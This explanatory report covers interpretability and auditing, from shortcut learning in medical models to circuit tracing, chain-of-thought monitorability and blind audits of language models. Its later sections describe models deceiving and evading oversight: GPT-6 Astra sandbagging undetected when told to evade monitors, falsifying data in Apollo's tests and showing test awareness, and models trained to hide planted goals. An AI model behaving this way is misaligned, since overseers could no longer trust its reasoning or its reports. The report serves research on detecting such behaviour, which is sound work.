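Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector that relies on it will pass the test. Zech and colleagues give the clearer example of a model for detecting a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as showing one also show a tube. A model that relies on tubes could do well on records from any hospital but might miss a patient who has not yet been treated.

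Researchers can also check a data set for shortcuts before it is used to train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" networks that each test whether one image property, such as sharpness, separates positive cases from negative ones. These networks found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open data set compiled by computer scientists, but none in three data sets curated by medical professionals. Each detective can find only the kind of shortcut it was built for, so researchers have to think of a property before they can test for it.

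### Why a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pattern that was real but would have been dangerous to act on. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than patients in general.

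Medical treatment had produced the pattern:

1. Doctors considered pneumonia very dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually admitted them directly to intensive care.
2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.
3. The facts the models received about each patient included asthma but not intensive care, so the models associated the better outcomes with asthma.
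4. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent people with asthma home, which would have deprived them of the treatment that had kept them alive.

In slides from a 2017 talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would also improve their results.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they worried about similar patterns they did not know about. So they chose logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. It was somewhat less accurate, with an AUC of 0.77 on one data set, compared with 0.86 for the neural network. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

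Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model that people could still read, using records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. The model has a curve for each fact about the patient, showing how much each possible value adds to the risk score. A few charts show how pairs of facts combine, and the patient's total score is the sum of all these parts. The asthma pattern was visible again, and the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The old rules had not included chest pain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, Caruana says that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too without anyone knowing, as the researchers had feared might happen.

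Ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem. Doctors had treated patients in the test data the same way as those in the training data, so rating people with asthma as low-risk would have improved a model's score. Whether this counts as an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

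Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert has to use medical judgement to decide how much it raises the risk, because the records contain too few untreated patients with asthma to estimate this. An auditor can ask who chose that figure and why.

### Scrambling a network to test its explanations

Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, and it is hard to tell whether its saliency map is correct, because nobody has a correct map for comparison. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested a minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning.

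The lending models show why. The simplest kind of saliency map gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. In a weighted sum these slopes are the weights, so the explanation is (0.5, 0.5) for the half-and-half model and (1.1, −0.1) for the income-heavy model. If a tool gave the same explanation for both, that explanation would describe the applicant rather than the model.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. In a separate test, they trained one network on true labels and another on shuffled ones, then compared the two networks' maps for the same images.

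Maps based on plain slopes changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM. But two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps even after the researchers randomised the weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. A doctor might find such a map convincing because it outlines the right organ, even though the map would look nearly the same if the network's weights were random.

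Results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. This method multiplies a measure of the slope by each pixel's distance from a baseline, which is often a black image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels match the baseline, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the output and which counted against it, but a person could still make out the object in the map.

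*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. If a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper describes tests with two objects per picture, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp and plain slopes both passed these tests. A method's failure in the original test may therefore be due as much to the pictures as to the method.

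Passing the randomisation test is also limited evidence that a map is accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image network designed to be interpretable. The maps changed greatly when the weights did, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that depends on every weight could still highlight the wrong region.

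### Planting a cue and looking for it

A better test uses a network with a known shortcut that the researchers put there themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The networks sorted the hand X-rays by bone age, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background instead.

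They then confirmed that each faulty network relied on its cue. They added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes, and required the network to switch to the class linked to the cue more than 85% of the time. A sound network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The correct saliency map for a faulty network and a tagged X-ray highlights the tag and nothing else. The researchers scored each method's maps by their similarity to the correct map, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. Four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays, so they all highlighted the tag fairly well. But when the researchers gave tagged X-rays to a sound network, which ignored the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An auditor who saw such a map might reject a sound network. Guided BackProp had the highest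 score in both cases, perhaps because a printed tag has sharp edges.

None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A blur has no outline, and it is hard to tell from a coloured map whether a network is responding to a background or to its sharpness.

In the test most relevant to an auditor, she does not know about the tag and sees only X-rays without it. For three of the four methods, a faulty network's maps of these X-rays resembled a sound network's only weakly (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault did change the maps. But an auditor usually has no sound network for comparison, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray points to a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot conclusively detect an unknown shortcut.

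They also tested two other kinds of tool. TCAV estimates how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than saliency maps, but it missed the blur. The other tool used Koh and Liang's method to rank training images by influence. It helped only if the user already knew about the cue and chose a test image that contained it.

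*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also notes that researchers have no generally agreed way to compare explanation tools, which makes such disagreements hard to settle. The evidence for text is mixed too. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastings and colleagues in which the best attribution method depended on the task and the kind of cue.

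DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with saliency maps, and they recommend requiring explanation tools before machine learning is used in clinics. Their success is consistent with what Adebayo and colleagues found about when saliency maps work. The markers were visible, an earlier study had already warned about text on X-rays, and DeGrave's team tested their suspicion by editing images. A clinic that met the proposed requirement by attaching a map to every diagnosis would have none of these advantages.

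Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) that researchers should treat explainable machine learning as applied statistics. The comparison suits these experiments. A town's average income of £40,000 can mislead a reader who thinks it describes a typical household, since a few very rich residents may have raised it. A saliency map also condenses a large calculation, in its case into an image that people can take in at a glance. To use the map properly, an auditor needs to know which quantity it summarises and how often the method gives a false alarm. She also needs to know who produced it, because researchers have shown that people can manipulate explanations.

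### Whether explanations help people reject a faulty model

A tool that scores badly in a laboratory could still help someone who combines it with common sense. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues, but not the other. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

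| Explanation shown | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the faulty model. With a warning, only the group that saw concept scores did so.

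The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the tools than this summary. People who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, whereas unwarned people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer with no firm opinion is unlikely to stop a release. The influential training images seem to have made people more doubtful of both models, which does not help them tell the two apart. A one-point difference is also weak evidence, because among people who saw no explanation, those who had been warned rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, and it is hard to see why a warning would have that effect.

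People in other studies also often got less from explanations than one might expect. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as evidence that practitioners and researchers struggle to use explanations to identify shortcuts. They also describe a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on image classifiers, in which attributions helped users no more than showing them the most similar training images.

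### More trust and fewer appeals

Explanations can also change how people feel about a decision, whether or not it is correct. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reported an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

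| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose by 1.4 points, a large change on such a scale. The researchers attribute the effect mostly to respect. People who received an explanation felt that the court had taken them seriously, and this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

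None of these scores measures whether participants could tell a correct ruling from a mistaken one. If an explanation makes people less likely to appeal against both kinds, more mistakes will stand. Fewer appeals would be welcome if the court were usually right and most of the prevented appeals were hopeless, but that depends on the court's error rate, not on the explanation. Participants also answered questions about an imaginary case, and people who face prison or the loss of a home may behave differently.

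*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* treats correcting errors and respecting the dignity of the person affected as separate reasons for letting people contest a decision. A court might show respect by giving a courteous general account of its software, but to correct errors, the litigant needs an explanation that is specific to her case and faithful to what the model did. The Dublin experiment is good evidence that explanations make people feel respected, but an auditor should not accept higher trust scores as evidence that explanations help people find mistakes.

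### Using models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin proposed using interpretable models whenever the stakes are high. A person can read an interpretable model's calculation directly, without a separate tool that might misdescribe it. The asthma case is a good argument for this, because the researchers found the dangerous pattern in a readable model and could correct it without retraining.

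People usually object that readable models are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The first three methods in the table are readable to some degree, and the other two combine the votes of many small decision trees.

| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
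|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| One curve per fact | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs of facts | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model with curves and pairs did best on the first task and practically tied for first on the second. Logistic regression did worst on both, so whether readable models lose accuracy depends on which readable model is used. These figures date from 2015 and do not include neural networks, though Caruana claimed in his 2017 abstract that the newer readable models appeared to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. Newer methods may have changed the ranking.

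Model multiplicity is a further reason to expect good readable models for data of this kind. Many models fit a table of patient records about equally well, and one of them may be simple enough to read. An operator who claims to need an opaque model could reasonably be asked to show how much less accurate a readable one trained on the same data would be.

That reasoning is weaker for images. A patient's age means the same thing in every record, but the pixel in the top left corner may show a shoulder in one X-ray and a marker in the next. Zech and colleagues, who used a network with 6,963,081 weights, consider medicine's usual standard of reporting every coefficient "fundamentally incompatible" with such models. Text poses a similar problem because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

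DeGrave and colleagues tried a partial remedy while looking for the cause of the shortcuts. They used a network trained on ordinary photographs to reduce each X-ray to 1,024 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. Although the final step was a simple weighted sum, nobody could say what the 1,024 numbers stood for. The model's performance still dropped at new hospitals by about as much as before.

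Other researchers design image networks that show how much each patch of the picture contributed to the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* presents one example. Such a network could expose a model's reliance on a marker in the corner. It would be less useful against the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. Most squares of an X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the hospital, so a model that relied only on the lungs could still be recognising the scanner.

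Even a model built from a table takes effort and knowledge to read. The pneumonia model has 56 curves and charts, and predicting returns to hospital involved thousands of facts about each patient. Some of the curves are also easy to misunderstand. In the heart-rate curve, 91% of patients have a value of 0, because whoever recorded the data entered 0 when staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. A reader who did not know this could draw the wrong conclusion from a legible chart, just as a reader who knew nothing about asthma might have accepted that it protects people from pneumonia.

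## Experiments on what happens inside language models and whether auditors can find it

Language models can explain their answers in plain words. If a lender used a chatbot to assess loan applications, a refused applicant could ask it for the reason and get a clear reply, but she wouldn't know whether the reply described the calculation that led to the refusal. A model learns to write explanations by imitating the ones in its training data, and a good imitation need not match what happens inside the model.

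### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did a sum with how it explained doing it (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

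Inside the model, the researchers found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, with something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5, to get 95. The researchers found no step in which it carried a 1.

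The school method does show that 95 is correct, so the model's explanation justifies the answer, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached it. That hardly matters for a sum, which anyone can check, but it would matter for a loan. A chatbot could justify a refusal by citing the applicant's debts, which might be a good reason, when it had actually refused her because of her postcode.

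### Replacing, linking and intervening

The researchers found the two calculations with circuit tracing, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it has no clear meaning. Ameisen and colleagues therefore first trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 9. The training loss penalises errors in the reproduction and having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average. People then label a feature by reading text that activates it.

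The researchers then link the features that are active for one prompt. A feature's influence on a later one is its activity multiplied by the weight of the link between them, so a feature with an activity of 2 and a link weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The later feature adds up all its contributions, much as the lending score adds up income and postcode. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other elements, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

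The resulting diagram describes the replacement network, which may not work the way the original does. The researchers therefore test the diagram by suppressing or boosting a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For instance, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, Dallas features activated Texas features, which promoted Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. The diagram also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised association as well.

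Interventions on the sum gave a messier result. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two-part account is therefore roughly right but incomplete.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that did not ask for a sum. Haiku used it to predict 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An auditor who looked only at arithmetic questions would have missed that the same part of the model affects citations.

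### How much of the model the method captures

For a small 18-layer model, the replacement network predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The researchers had excluded cases the original got wrong and easy cases, in which it was at least 80% confident. They do not give a matching figure for Haiku, but its replacement network reproduced the original's internal activity less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with about 11.5% for the small model.

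When they study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the replacement's output match the original's exactly. The correction has no readable meaning, and sometimes it makes up nearly all of the relevant part of the diagram. This happened in a test where Haiku refused a request for malicious software typed in scrambled letters, so the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request.

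The method also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it draws information from. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The diagram traced its answer, B, to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It did not show the more important step, how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

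Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. A positive finding is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. If a diagram shows that postcode features contributed to a refusal, and suppressing them reverses it, an auditor has good evidence that the model used the postcode. But if no postcode features appear, the postcode may still have affected the refusal through attention or the unreadable correction.

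Labels are another source of error. The researchers at first thought the feature for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because the text that followed it usually contained such a sum. They could correct the label by testing all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can list every possible case for a feature labelled "harmful request" or "unreliable borrower".

### Reasoning that a model writes before it answers

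Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Many newer models write a chain of thought first and use it to produce the answer, so it ought to be better evidence of how they reached it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents that process.

Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the results of this test on QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, three models trained to reason in writing. They were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which tests whether a model defers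 to the user.

Researchers also edit the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. If the model gives the same answer after they spoil a step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Lie to Me* reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning. A faithfulness rate measured on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how faithfully the same model would explain a loan decision.

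Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to look inside Haiku while it wrote an unfaithful chain of thought. They asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. Internally, it had worked backward from the suggested 4, dividing by 5 to find a cosine that would fit.

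The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5. Suppressing each one moved the model away from 0.8. When they varied the suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at whatever number they suggested. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 64, the model correctly calculated 8 whatever the suggestion.

An auditor with only black-box access could show that the model was following the suggestion by varying it. White-box access let Lindsey and colleagues also describe how the model did so. But they acknowledge that having a clear guess about what they would find made the case easier than a real audit. They also could not explain why the model turned to the suggested answer at all, because that depends on attention.

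### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

A chain of thought can be useful to an auditor without being completely faithful, as long as it contains what she needs to know. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone who reads the chain of thought can tell what the model did or is about to do. A chain of thought that contains nothing false can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the factor that mattered most.

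In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's coverage of GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there.

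OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or another planted change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, it had to identify the steps Astra had taken or detect misconduct, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions and final output, or all three.

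OpenAI scored the monitor by essentially multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones would score 0.72. One that flags everything would score 0, so a developer could not raise the score simply by making the monitor more suspicious.

The monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it read only the chain of thought, and generally also when it saw everything. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed for longer ones, except in two tests. One involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the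 opinion. Astra's final answers in that test did, however, acknowledge the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The monitor did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and final output, but part of that improvement came from a test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. In such cases, a reader of its chain of thought has nothing to examine. The system card refers to tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer a version with reasoning switched off. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI found no evidence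 that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks it can do with little written reasoning.

Forkast reported that one measure of how well a model can control its chain of thought on request rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast describes this as an improvement, but OpenAI considers it undesirable because a chain of thought that a model can shape is less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI has the weights, the data and the training records but is still investigating the cause, which makes this a case of learning opacity. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra directly for what its chain of thought contained. It knows that control increased during reinforcement learning and is correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning.

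Outside critics have focused on Astra's design, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. OpenAI is confident that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

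OpenAI's main defence of the release is that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, so there is less misconduct to detect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, so Apollo did not regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence either way. Apollo detected this awareness by reading the chain of thought, so if future models write down less of their reasoning, auditors may also lose their best warning that a test is unrealistic.

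### Words that a model is ready to use but has not written

The system card mentions methods based on a model's internal activity as one alternative to reading its chain of thought. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes one such method, called the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words that a model's internal state disposes it to write, now or later, whether or not it writes them.

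At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculate how strongly a tiny change in each number would affect the model's final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They average these rates of change, or slopes, over a thousand ordinary texts. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian. If raising one number by 1 increases the score for the word "fake" by 0.4 in one text and by nothing in another, the average slope is 0.2. When that number is 5 in a new text, it adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the score for "fake". The lens adds up the contributions of all the numbers for every word in the vocabulary, rescales the totals and lists the highest-scoring words.

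The lens averages over many texts because a number might promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. The average picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer. With other prompts, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a hidden instruction in a search result.

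A list of plausible words would be weak evidence by itself, as with the saliency maps that looked like edge detectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suppressed the internal patterns that the lens picks out. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This supports the claim that several of the model's processes use the same pattern, and that it does more than prepare the model to write the word "France".

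In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. However, removing the patterns also alters the model, so the result does not directly measure what the unaltered model would do in a real situation.

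In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained this directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding patterns undid most of the improvement. The patterns the model uses for reporting therefore also influence its behaviour. Developers can train these patterns, however, so an auditor who finds "honest" in the lens needs an intervention to show that the pattern affects what the model does.

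These experiments show that some of what a model can put into words plays a causal role in its reasoning. But the lens gives an incomplete record. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the patterns the lens picks out. The addition example may illustrate this, since a model could easily have a pattern for "carry" and still add by a different method that it cannot describe.

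### A model with a hidden goal

To test whether these tools would help in an audit, researchers need a model with a fault they know. They can train the fault into the model and ask someone who hasn't been told about the fault to find it, which is called a blind audit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues made an influential model for this purpose by training it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers in training.

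According to a summary by Lindsey and colleagues, the model's training data included a fictional study claiming that reward models had odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes or for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to satisfy preferences from the study that it had never been trained to satisfy. This indicates that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits.

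Lindsey and colleagues examined the model with circuit tracing and found a feature that represented the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and others like it, the model's probability of adding a verse about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In answers about law schools, the share of samples that told users to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that told them to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

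This links the hidden goal to the behaviour much more firmly than an interview could, since the model had been trained not to discuss the subject. But the researchers already knew the goal, so the test was not blind. They had also trained their replacement network on data that included the fictional study, so it could learn a feature for exactly that concept. An outside auditor without the training data might not have had such a feature to find. The Jacobian lens needs only ordinary text, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please reward models in this way, though they also knew about the fault already.

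The chocolate habit was a partial exception. The model recommended chocolate mostly through direct links from cooking to chocolate, and the general goal contributed only weakly. The same training had produced both a broad strategy and this narrow habit, and an auditor who found the habit might have stopped looking before finding the strategy.

### An automated auditor and 56 flawed models

One hidden goal is too few to compare auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. They based their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B.

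The researchers planted each fault in two ways, training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. At first the models often admitted to the fault when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method showed them examples of evasive answers, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 faults with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

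The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write the flawed model's instructions and chat with it, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor had to submit ten guesses about the fault. The audit counted as a success if a third model judged that any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

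| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

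The three most successful tools needed only the model's outputs, but they required more control over the input format than an ordinary chat window gives. When the model continues raw text or writes the user's next message, it is no longer in the role of assistant, in which it learned to conceal the fault. When the auditor supplies the start of an answer, the model stays in that role but can be led into answers it would otherwise avoid. These techniques did better than chat only when the helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

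Tools that inspect or change a model's internal activity helped less. With these tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but it hardly changed for models that had learned from conversations. Haiku succeeded less often with the honesty tool than with chat alone, even though it could still chat with the model. An auditor with limited time can waste it on a misleading tool, which complicates the argument that white-box access can only help because every black-box test remains available.

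Sheshadri and colleagues call part of this problem the tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced accurate evidence about the fault in separate tests, but the auditor used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess. Similarly, people who looked at saliency maps still rated a faulty dog classifier in the middle of the scale. The results may also reflect the abilities of Haiku, a small model, more than what a skilled person could do with the same tools. They predate the Jacobian lens by five months, though they include its forerunner, the logit lens, which provided little benefit.

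Success rates differed widely between faults. Using chat alone, the auditor identified the fault related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, the count for deference rose to 41 and the count for animal welfare fell to 37. Combining tools might therefore reveal more faults than using any single one, while an auditor who repeats the same audit many times might keep missing the same fault.

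### False alarms

The success rates in the table cannot be compared with the accuracy of a medical test. An auditor who submits ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed, and broad guesses such as "flatters the user" will sometimes be right by chance. All 56 models also had a planted fault, so the success rate does not measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

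The false-alarm rate could decide whether an automated auditor is useful. Suppose a regulator audits 100 models, 5 of which have a serious fault. An auditor that finds 58% of real faults would catch about 3 of the 5. If it also wrongly flagged 20% of sound models, a rate invented for this example, it would flag 19 of the other 95. Someone would then have to investigate 22 flagged models, only 3 of which had a serious fault. To measure the real rate, a benchmark would have to include sound models and penalise wrong guesses.

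OpenAI's tests of Astra do take innocent cases into account, and show that a monitor can easily misjudge them. In the programming test, the monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for suspected cheating when the model had only tried a workaround and then removed it. Some of the apparent differences between the two models came from such mistakes, not from how openly either model had described its conduct.

### Whether planted flaws resemble learned ones

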